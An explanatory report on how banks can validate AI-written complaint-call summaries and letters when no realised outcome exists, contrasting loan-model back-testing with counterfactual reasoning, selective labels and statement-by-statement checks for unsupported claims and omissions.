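# Validating AI summaries and drafts when there is no right answer to check against

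## How outcomes analysis works for a model that predicts

Model validation means judging whether a model is fit for its stated use. Banks built much of the discipline around models that predict, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and they gave the job to validators, people independent of the developers. Validators of predictive models have a great advantage because they can later see what happened, such as whether the borrower defaulted, which is called the realised outcome. Outcomes analysis means comparing a model's outputs with the real-world results that its developers meant it to predict.

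Banks also use language models to summarise files and draft letters, and validators have to judge those tools. Suppose a bank uses one to summarise recorded complaint calls, and staff read the summaries when they decide how much compensation to offer. No later event shows what the right summary was. A validator can check the summary against the call, ask reviewers which of two versions they prefer, measure how far reviewers agree, look at what staff edit, or test whether staff decide as well with the summary as with the call itself. Each method replaces part of what outcomes analysis provides for a loan model, but it is hard to tell which part without knowing how outcomes analysis works.

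### What the validator examines

A predictive scoring model takes facts about a case and returns a numerical score. For a loan, the facts might be the applicant's income, existing debts and record of missed payments, and the score is the probability that the applicant will default within a set period, such as twelve months. Developers fit the model to old loans whose outcomes they already know. The bank then uses the score to accept or refuse applicants, set interest rates, or decide how much money to hold against losses.

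Three federal agencies issue the US guidance on such models: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Their joint text of 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, the validator reviews the model's design, including the developers' assumptions, choice of data, judgement calls and tests. The validator should notice at this stage if, for example, the developers fitted the formula only to loans from years of low unemployment. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works after launch, because a bank's products, customers and market conditions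 change.

The agencies generally expect validation before a model's first use, so developers test the model on old loans whose outcomes are already known. They either hold some loans back from the fitting and score them afterwards (out-of-sample testing), or fit the model to loans from earlier years and score loans from later ones (out-of-time testing). The agencies count testing during development as a form of outcomes analysis, alongside later checks on the model in use.

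They also ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are skilled enough to find a model's faults, independent enough to be objective about them, and influential enough to get the model changed.

### A back-test on 1,000 loans

To back-test a model, a validator takes the model's past predictions and counts how often the predicted event occurred. Suppose a bank made 1,000 loans and the model gave each a 4% chance of default within twelve months. The prediction for the group is 1,000 × 0.04 = 40 defaults. When the twelve months are up, the validator counts 55 defaults in the bank's records.

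Fifteen extra defaults might be bad luck. To find out how much luck can do, the validator treats each loan as an independent draw with a 4% chance of default. The number of defaults then follows a binomial distribution, and its standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from 40, is

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) = √38.4 ≈ 6.2.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a z-score of (55 − 40) / 6.2 ≈ 2.4. If the true rate were 4%, a count of 55 or more would occur only a little over 1% of the time, so 4% is probably too low for these loans.

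The weak point of this test is its assumption that loans default independently. Many borrowers lose their jobs at once when a large employer closes, and defaults rise across whole portfolios in a recession. If the defaults of any two loans have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of defaults among n loans is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Even if ρ is only 0.005, this factor is about 6, which raises the standard deviation from 6.2 to about 15 and lowers z to about 1, so 55 defaults would not be unusual. The validator therefore has to justify an estimate of ρ before relying on the z-score, typically using how much default rates varied between past years.

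The number of loans also matters. If the bank had made only 100 such loans, it would have expected 4 defaults, and the validator could have learned almost nothing from seeing 5 or 6.

### Calibration and ranking

The back-test above tests calibration, which is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. One group of loans with identical scores is not enough for this test, because a model may be right about safe borrowers and wrong about risky ones. Validators therefore sort loans into bands by predicted risk and repeat the count in each. The example below adds a safer band and a riskier band to the 4% band. Each band holds 1,000 loans, the figures are again invented, and the z-scores assume the loans are independent.

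| Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Observed rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| 4% | 40 | 55 | 5.5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 131 | 13.1% | 3.3 |

The predicted risk is too low in every band, and in the two riskier bands the gap is hard to attribute to chance. The model still ranks the bands correctly, because loans with higher scores defaulted more often. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen loan that defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen loan that did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For the 198 defaults and 2,802 other loans in the table, the AUC is about 0.71.

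A model can have either property without the other. Multiplying every prediction in the table by 1.32 raises the expected total from 150 to 198, the number observed. The bands then predict 1.3%, 5.3% and 13.2%, close to the observed rates, but the AUC is unchanged because the predictions stay in the same order. Conversely, a model that gave all 3,000 borrowers the same 6.6% would match the total exactly but would be useless for choosing between applicants.

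Whether poor ranking or poor calibration does more harm depends on how the model is used. A lender that accepts the better-ranked half of its applicants can tolerate poor calibration for a while, but one that uses the predicted default rate to set interest rates or reserves loses money on every loan whose risk the model underestimates.

### What happens after a breach

The bank sets thresholds in advance for how much error is too much, since statistics alone can't determine that. For example, it might require an investigation of any band where z is above 2 or below -2. Even a well-calibrated model will exceed that threshold by chance about 5% of the time in each band, so a bank that checks twenty bands a quarter should expect roughly one false alarm each quarter. That is a good reason to look for what the agencies call "persistent deviations" and not to reject a model over one bad count.

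A validator who finds a breach would sensibly check the data first. Someone may have changed the definition of default, included loans whose twelve months have not ended, or counted some accounts twice. If the extra defaults are real, it matters whether they are concentrated in one band, region or product, and whether other lenders also had extra defaults that year.

The right fix depends on what is wrong with the model. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies list adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as the possible responses, and leave the choice to the bank. Recalibration changes the predicted rates but keeps the ranking, as the factor of 1.32 did above. If the ranking is wrong, recalibration won't help, and the developers have to revisit the data and the variables. In the meantime, the bank can correct the model's output manually, which is called an overlay, or restrict what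 staff may use the model for.

The validator then tests the correction the same way as the original model, by counting defaults again once the outcomes of another year's loans are known. A bad correction is therefore as easy to detect as a bad model.

### What the method depends on

This analysis depends on some features of lending that are easy to take for granted. One is that the model's output is a number about a defined event. Defaults can be counted only once the term is defined. A common definition is a payment more than 90 days late, which lets two clerks who look at the same account reach the same answer. If the model had returned only a comment that an applicant looked somewhat stretched, the validator could not have filled in the column of expected defaults.

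Outcomes analysis also requires a later record of whether the predicted event happened. Payment systems log missed payments whether or not anyone is validating a model. For the loans it made, a bank can eventually compare each prediction with what happened, though a twelve-month prediction takes twelve months to check. The bank never learns how the applicants it refused would have behaved.

The record does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. A validator who admires the model and one who distrusts it will both count 55 defaults. If the bank had instead asked its loan officers to mark each score as reasonable or unreasonable, it could have averaged and charted the marks, but they would have measured what the officers think of the scores, and the officers might all share the same mistake. The agencies note that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes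 analysis helps to evaluate how good that judgement was.

### Where the rules stand

The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on model risk management from 2011 until SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve attributed the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling.

The revised guidance keeps outcomes analysis but covers it more briefly. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, reports that the agencies kept all three components of validation but dropped detailed passages on topics such as early-warning metrics, the analysis of overrides, and back-tests of value at risk (an estimate of how much a trading portfolio could lose). The 2011 text covered validators' reporting lines and pay, whereas the new one puts less weight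 on their place in the organisation and ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review. The agencies now consider the guidance most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it, but they can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

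The complaint-call tool falls outside the guidance. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and a summary of a phone call is not obviously an estimate. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. So the agencies still expect the bank to govern its summariser, but SR 26-2 does not specify what to test.

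The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, according to the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a notice from the consultancy CRA dated 9 July, still described the request as planned. There was no clear sign of it by early December 2026, though a bank that needs to be certain can check the Federal Register.

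In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners under the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is roughly the office's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) leaves non-generative models to the April guidance and describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic ones. It suggests matching controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to helping with internal drafting.

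A bank could not rely heavily on that illustration for the complaint-call tool because, although the tool only writes text for internal readers, those readers decide what customers are paid. The framework also does not require the bank to use any particular test. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The paper does report that monitoring under the framework may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

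Other countries define a model differently, and CRA calls the international approaches increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs in its definition. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions included AI and machine-learning methods in the definition in its Guideline E-23, which was published in final form in September 2025 and takes effect in May 2027. A tool that SR 26-2 leaves out could therefore count as a model in Britain or Canada, and a validator there would have to work out what testing its performance means when the output is prose.

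## Why a summary or draft has no outcome to check against

This report uses an invented bank, with invented numbers, as its running example. The bank receives 2,000 complaint calls a month, averaging 22 minutes each. Software transcribes each call, and a language model turns the transcript into a summary of about 150 words. A case handler who did not take the call reads the summary and decides how much compensation to offer, from nothing to $1,000. Handlers may listen to the recording, but they seldom have time.

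In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) give summarising complaint calls as an example of how banks use generative AI. They work at Wells Fargo but don't write on its behalf. They keep "outcome analysis" as a heading for their proposed tests, following the older US guidance. Under that heading, the validator checks whether a summary captures all the key points, misrepresents any facts, and is coherent and grammatical. These checks are sensible, but none of them uses an actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

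For example, a customer phones her bank about a $35 late fee, which it charged after its own app failed on the day her payment was due. Eleven minutes in, she mentions that a clerk promised two weeks ago to refund the fee. Near the end, she adds that the fee left her account short, so her rent payment bounced and her landlord charged her $60.

### More than one summary can be good

One summary of this call might open with the app failure and the fee. A second might open with the broken promise, because the bank will want to apologise for it, and a third might list the events by date. All three could be accurate, complete and usable by a handler. The bank therefore has no ground truth, meaning no accepted correct answer to mark the output against. It could ask an experienced handler to write a model summary and score the tool on how closely it matches. But a good summary in a different order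 would lose marks, while one that copied most of the handler's phrases and left out the $60 might do well.

The tool may also produce different summaries of the same call. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose language model can answer the same question with two different paragraphs, "both defensible". By contrast, if a loan model scored the same applicant at 2% in the morning and 9% in the afternoon, the validator would know that something had broken.

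This is the least serious gap in this section. Many summaries of the call are good, but many more are plainly bad, such as one that wrongly gives the fee as $350. A validator can find such errors by checking the source, here the recording, without first deciding which summary is best.

### A person decides before anything happens

After the call, the customer may accept the bank's offer, contest it or close her account. She never sees the summary. She responds to the offer, which doesn't depend on the summary alone. A handler who reads a poor summary may suspect that something is missing, play the recording and make a fair offer. Another may read an excellent summary and still misapply the compensation policy.

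A drafted letter also has no outcome to check against. Staff may rewrite half of it before sending it, and the customer's reply will depend at least as much on the amount of money involved as on the wording.

The loan model's 4% was a prediction about default, so the validator can compare it with the 55 defaults in 1,000 loans. This is true even though people's decisions affect defaults too, as when a bank offers a struggling borrower easier terms. The call summary contains no prediction about what the customer will do next, so the validator would have nothing to compare with later events even if the bank knew everything that happened to her.

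### The decision that nobody made

The validator could still ask whether the summary led to a worse decision than the full call would have done. This is a question about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same case under the alternative. Some notation makes it exact. For complaint number *i*:

- Dᵢ(1) is the offer the handler makes after reading the summary.
- Dᵢ(0) is the offer the same handler would have made after hearing the full call.
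- Lᵢ(d) is the loss from offering the amount d, a number that measures how bad that decision is.

The effect of the summary on this complaint is

Δᵢ = Lᵢ(Dᵢ(1)) − Lᵢ(Dᵢ(0)).

A positive Δᵢ means that the summary made the decision worse. D(1) and D(0) come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses them for judges' bail decisions with and without a computer's recommendation.

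Suppose the bank measures loss as the dollar gap between its offer and what its policy entitles the customer to. A careful review of the late-fee call finds that she was entitled to $95, the fee plus the landlord's charge. The tool's summary omits the landlord's charge, and the handler offers $35, so the loss is $60. How much of that loss the summary caused depends on what the handler would have offered if the summary had included the charge.

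| Offer the handler would have made after the full call | Loss from that offer | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| $95, having caught both charges | $0 | +$60 |
| $35, having also missed the landlord's charge | $60 | $0 |
| $0, having lost the thread and rejected the complaint | $95 | −$35 |

The bank's files look the same in all three rows, showing only a summary and an offer of $35. In the last row, the flawed summary benefited the customer.

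The table also relies on the $95, which the bank does not have on file either. It is expensive to get that number, but the bank can do it by paying experienced staff to listen to the call and apply the policy. They may disagree about it, which would be a second problem. But review cannot recover the offer this handler would have made that day if she had worked from the recording.

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), a translation of part of a 1923 Polish paper, describes a way to compare crop varieties sown on different plots of a field. Each variety is represented by an urn with one ball per plot, and each ball is labeled with the yield the variety would give on that plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes the balls for that plot from all the others. The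 other yields stay unknown because a farmer can sow only one variety on a plot.

If *u* is a person or thing that could receive either a treatment *t* or an alternative *c*, the effect of the treatment on *u* is Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u), the difference between *u*'s responses to the two. Nobody can observe both responses on the same *u*, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). One of his examples is a pupil who spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. He credits Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) with first applying these ideas to the study of causes.

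Having the handler listen to the recording afterwards and decide again would solve the problem only under two assumptions, which Holland sets out. The handler's response to the recording must not depend on when it is measured, and having already worked from the summary must not affect it. A scientist may persuade herself that both assumptions hold for a piece of laboratory equipment, but they are hard to believe of a handler who already knows the story and has settled on $35. Using a second handler avoids this difficulty, but that person might have made a different offer from the same summary.

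Holland's other solution is to estimate an average over many cases, with some under one condition and the rest under the other. Experiments on readers' decisions supply the missing comparison this way. They can estimate the average Δ over many complaints, but not the Δ for the customer with the late fee.

The problem also rules out back-testing, a quick test that validators of loan models take for granted. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that nobody can back-test a system in which a person makes the final decision. The bank could run a new version of its tool on last year's calls overnight. This would produce new summaries, but it would not show what offers handlers would have made after reading them.

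### Loan models have gaps too

Loan models are harder to check than the comparison so far has suggested, because a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This is an example of what researchers call the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail, where the court doesn't find out whether a defendant would have failed to return unless the judge releases him.

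D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. If the model rejected someone the loan officers had approved, he could check its decision against the repayment record, but if it approved someone they had rejected, there was no loan to check. The mistakes that go unseen this way mainly hurt applicants who would have repaid a loan but never got one.

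*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The default rate on the loans it made was 4.2%. Across all applications, the rate could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if all 5,780 refused applicants would have repaid, to 61%, if all of them would have defaulted. Statisticians have methods for narrowing such a range, but according to the paper, the data do not identify what those methods are meant to correct.

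Ignoring the refused applicants can also make a bad model look good. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024) simulated a lender and tested its model only on past accepted applicants. The test suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but the figure was about 21% on a representative set of new applicants.

Still, the German bank has both a prediction and an event to compare for each of the 4,000 loans it made, while the complaint-call bank lacks such a pair for every one of its complaints. Its missing offer could be anything from $0 to $1,000, so for the customer with the late fee, the bank knows only that Δ lies between −$845 and +$60. The range for every other complaint on file is similarly useless.

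A lender can also pay to learn the missing outcomes by approving some loans at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on such loans, which covered the whole range of applicants, and used them to check methods of estimating a model's AUC, the measure of ranking. The typical error was 0.12 when they ignored refused applicants and 0.01 when they filled in those applicants' likely outcomes from prior estimates of their risk. Even without random approvals, some of the missing outcomes are available, because one loan officer may accept an applicant whom another would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a method on such differences.

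A lender that approves loans at random can see how each of those loans turns out. But if the bank in the complaint-call example assigned summaries at random, it would still see only one of the two possible offers for each complaint.

Some medical predictions can be checked against an outcome for only some patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. The researchers score the model normally on patients whose outcome is certain and use experts' guesses for the rest. A validator could likewise ask experienced handlers to guess what a colleague would have offered after the full call, but would have no cases with a certain answer to check those guesses against.

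Predictions can also change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because drivers may avoid a road where a jam is forecast. In lending, a prediction can instead help cause the outcome it predicts. A borrower with a high predicted risk of default gets a high interest rate, and the higher payments may make him default.

This does limited damage to a back-test. The validator still sees the predictions and the defaults, and can check whether 4% of these borrowers defaulted at the rates they were charged. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence events. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable, so a clean back-test does not prove that the bank treated its borrowers well.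 The validator would need a counterfactual to know whether the man with the high interest rate would have repaid at a lower one.

The two problems can occur together. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a lender who keeps retraining on accepted applicants alone can end up with a model as far from the right one as the permitted range allows, even when the predictions influence nobody. They also show how to keep the error within a known bound if the lender can put upper and lower limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. The bound tightens as the lender observes more outcomes.

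The missing counterfactual therefore also affects predictive models. A validator who asks whether loan officers decide better with a score than without it faces the same gap as one validating a summariser. But the loan model's validator can also check whether the scores match the defaults, which isn't possible for a tool that makes no prediction.

### Reopened complaints and appeals

The bank does learn of later events that follow a complaint, but these are poor substitutes for defaults. Customers reopen complaints, appeal to outside bodies and write in to correct mistakes. The bank logs all of these events, which happen whether or not anyone is validating the tool.

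Outcomes such as appeals arrive late. Loan defaults are slow too, but the bank decides when to refit its loan model, whereas an outside provider may update a language model without notice, as Informa Connect warns. The version that wrote the summary may be gone by the time an appeal is decided.

Reopened complaints and appeals also have many causes. A customer may reopen a complaint because the offer was too low, the letter was curt, the reply took six weeks or a newspaper ran a story about bank fees. If the bank makes its appeal form easier to find, appeals will rise even though the summaries have not changed.

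The worst problem is that the log contains only the errors someone noticed. The customer with the late fee received $35, but she does not know that the summary left out her landlord's charge, and may assume that the bank never pays for such charges.

Suppose a bank handles 2,000 complaints a month and customers normally reopen 3% of them, or 60. Now suppose that omissions in the summaries cause handlers to underpay 100 customers a month who would otherwise have accepted their offers, and that one in ten of those customers objects. The number of reopened complaints rises from 60 to 70. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6, so the rise is only about 1.3 standard deviations, and a manager would probably take it for an ordinary bad month even though the tool has led the bank to underpay one customer in twenty. Over a year, the extra 120 cases would stand out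 clearly (about 4.5 standard deviations), but only if nothing else changed in that year, which is unlikely at a bank.

Customers who receive too much compensation rarely object, so a tool that exaggerated every grievance could cost the bank a lot of money while reducing the number of reopened complaints.

The bank should still investigate when a customer reopens a complaint. Someone can compare the call recording with the summary and establish whether the tool made an error on that call. But a low count of reopened complaints is weak evidence that the tool works, since the count would also be low if customers had given up.

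### Five claims a validator might support

Without a realised outcome to settle the matter, "the tool works" could mean several things, and a validator has to choose which of them to test. For the complaint-call tool there are at least five candidates:

1. The summary is faithful to its source. The call bears out everything in it, and it omits nothing that the handler needed.
2. People prefer it to an alternative, such as a colleague's handwritten note.
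3. Reviewers accept it as good enough to use.
4. Handlers decide as well with it as they would with the full call.
5. End results are no worse for customers or for the bank.

The list runs roughly from what is easiest to test to what the bank cares about most. Success at one step doesn't carry over to the next.

A 900-word summary could report every detail of the late-fee call correctly, and most handlers would still prefer the 150-word version. A summary can also be faithful to the call and still be untrue. If the customer gave the wrong date for the app failure, a faithful summary repeats it.

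Preference only ranks the versions being compared. If the tool and the colleague both left out the landlord's $60 charge, people would still prefer one version, perhaps by a wide margin, even though a reviewer who knew about the charge ought to reject both.

Acceptance by reviewers is closer to what the bank wants, but reviewers and handlers do different jobs. A reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell that it leaves out a charge. A reviewer who has the recording may spend half an hour on a text that a handler skims in a minute, with forty more in the queue. She may accept a summary that mentions the landlord's charge in its last line, which the handler never reaches.

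A tool that looks useful may not improve decisions, as the bail study by Ben-Michael and colleagues shows. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers gave a judge a computer's risk scores and recommendation in a random selection of hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without them and about 25% with them, so the judge did take some notice. But the rate of wrong decisions, measured by whether people missed court or committed new crimes, did not improve. Following the recommendations alone would have tended to produce worse decisions than the judge's. An expert panel might still have found the scores reasonable.

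Good decisions do not guarantee good results. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the recommendation affects what happens only through the judge's decision, and they designed the trial so that the arrested person did not know whether the judge had seen one. A bank could easily break that assumption. If staff paste the summary into the reply letter, the customer sees its mistakes and may appeal against a fair offer. The tool can also have effects that don't show up in any single offer. Handlers who listen to calls all day may notice that the app keeps failing on the first of the month and tell someone. If they read summaries instead, they may miss the pattern, and the app could keep failing and causing late fees even though every offer is as fair as before.

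## Checking what the source can settle: unsupported statements and omissions

A complaint call can have many good summaries, but most statements in any one summary are either right or wrong. For example, anyone with the recording can check whether the customer with the late fee said that her landlord charged her $60. Checks like this are the closest the validator of a summariser can get to counting defaults. They test whether the summary is faithful to its source, both in what it states and in what it leaves out.

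### Marking a summary statement by statement

The validator first has to choose which calls to check. Suppose one call in ten is difficult, because the line is poor or the customer has several complaints at once. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 difficult calls. The validator could instead check 150 difficult calls and 150 ordinary ones, then weight the results by how common each type is. If 9 of the difficult summaries and 3 of the ordinary ones contain a serious error, the error rates are 6% and 2%, and the rate across all calls is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 12 in 300, or 4%.

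A reviewer then splits each summary into single statements. "She paid late because the app failed, and a clerk promised a refund" contains four: she paid late, the app failed, the failure made her late, and a clerk promised a refund. The third is easy to miss, but whether the bank was at fault depends on it.

The reviewer marks each statement as supported by the call, contradicted by it, or absent from it, and grades the errors by severity. In this invented example, a minor error could not change the handler's offer, a moderate one could change it by less than $50, and a serious one by $50 or more.

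| Statement in the summary | What the recording contains | Mark | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank charged a $35 late fee | The same | Supported | |
| The app failed the day after the payment was due | It failed on the due date | Contradicted | Moderate |
| A clerk promised to refund the fee | The same | Supported | |
| The customer has banked here for nine years | Nothing on this | Absent | Minor |
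| (nothing) | Her landlord charged her $60 | Omission | Serious |

The reviewer should check against the recording rather than the transcript. If the transcription software turned $60 into $16, a summary with the $16 figure would match the transcript but still be wrong. For a drafted letter, the source also includes the case file and the handler's decision, because the support for a promise to pay within five days may not be in the recording.

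Reviewers tend to pass summaries that are mostly right when they give one verdict on the whole summary, though this is quicker than judging each sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models rate every sentence in four collections where human annotators had judged each summary as a whole. All five models objected to at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful, depending on the collection. When a person checked a sample of those sentences against the source, between 50% and 89% were unfaithful.

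The ranking of two tools can depend on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) checked 41,331 summaries of news articles sentence by sentence, using a language model that agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 14.7%. Microsoft's Edge browser had a higher share of supported sentences than Perplexity's Comet, 88.3% against 83.4%. But only 25.3% of Edge's summaries were accurate throughout, compared with 42.1% of Comet's, because Comet's errors were concentrated in fewer summaries.

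Percentages of statements also depend on how finely someone splits the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some language models extracted up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. The share of summaries with at least one serious error depends less on how the text is split, and is closer to what the bank needs to know because each summary leads to one offer.

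### Kinds of error and how much harm they could do

Medical researchers have the most practice at this kind of checking. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) took the doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits and had two OpenAI models summarise each visit. Pairs of emergency medicine residents then compared the summaries with the notes. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the method is still a good template.

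| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (the note has a different fact) | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination (the note has no such fact) | 64% | 42% |
| Omission of something relevant | 50% | 47% |
| None of these | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4, the newer model, made far fewer inaccurate statements than the older one but left things out almost as often. Its inaccuracies and inventions were mostly in the plan for the patient's care, where it added follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged. Its omissions were most common among the physical examination findings. A validator who knows where errors cluster can tell readers which parts to check against the source.

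A senior emergency physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was only 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The worst error, which scored 6, attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two left out a stroke alert and a measurement of pressure in the eye. A low average can hide errors like these, so the validator should report the worst ones individually.

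The stroke error occurred because someone had blanked out parts of the notes to protect patients' privacy, and GPT-4 filled in the gap. This was the model's most common kind of hallucination, with fifteen cases, but a hospital that gave it complete notes might have seen few of them. A bank that tests its tool on calls with the names and amounts removed could run into the same problem.

Graders also need to know whether to assume the reader will notice the error. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of AI-written visit notes, physicians rated each error by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. Assuming that nobody will correct the error is safer for the complaint-call tool, since handlers seldom play the recording.

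*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared ward-round records from physicians and two language models for patients with acute poisoning. The physicians' records averaged 1.38 errors, against 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. All three groups averaged roughly one fabrication for every four records. Omissions were again the most common error and accounted for most of the gap, averaging 0.68 per record for the physicians, 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek. These figures don't measure progress since GPT-4, because the task differs from summarising an emergency visit.

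A bank also cannot assume that a newer model will make fewer unsupported claims. The company Vectara uses an automated checker to rank models by how often their summaries of a supplied document contain such claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on Vectara's table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, worse than the 7.0% of its much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

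### Why omissions are harder to find

Users also complain more about omissions than about false statements. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' written comments on 147 chart summaries and counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of false information. One of the 5 was dangerous because the summary described a narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiology note described it as "severe". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and also found a higher rate of omissions (3.45%) than of hallucinations (1.47%).

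These counts probably understate the problem. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a reviewer can look up a false statement, but an omitted fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the whole source and decide what belonged in the summary. A 22-minute call runs to perhaps 3,000 words, so a 150-word summary must leave out nearly everything, and most of what it leaves out doesn't matter.

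People disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes software that suggests possible omissions from summaries of hospital stays. The software learned from 5,000 past admissions which sentences physicians tend to carry over from the notes into their own summaries. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences a physician would be most likely to use, and a language model checks which of them the AI summary doesn't cover. Two physicians independently reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries, 250 in all. At least one physician accepted 141 as meaningful omissions, but both accepted only 71, so requiring both to agree roughly halves the count.

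The software still did better than a language model that judged importance without being trained on past summaries. Of that model's 250 suggestions, at least one physician accepted 83 and both accepted 17. Nobody knows how many omissions either method missed, because checking would have meant reading around 580 sentences per admission. Software trained on past summaries also picks up the habits of the people who wrote them. If the bank's staff never recorded charges from landlords, software trained on their notes would treat those charges as unimportant.

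### Key facts and MedFactEval

A validator can ask experienced handlers to listen to a call and, before they see the tool's summary, list the facts that any usable summary must contain. For the late-fee call, the list might be the $35 fee, the app failure on the due date, the broken promise and the landlord's $60. Checking for omissions then becomes a yes-or-no question for each fact. The handlers make the list first because someone who has just read a fluent summary is likely to think it covers the main points.

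Grolleau and colleagues' MedFactEval is an example of this method. They drew 30 random inpatients from a Stanford hospital and had senior physicians choose three key facts for each, 90 in total, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Two AI systems then summarised every patient's notes. Seven physicians read the 60 summaries and recorded whether each key fact was present, and their majority view became the standard. A "jury" of ten language models answered the same questions, also deciding by majority.

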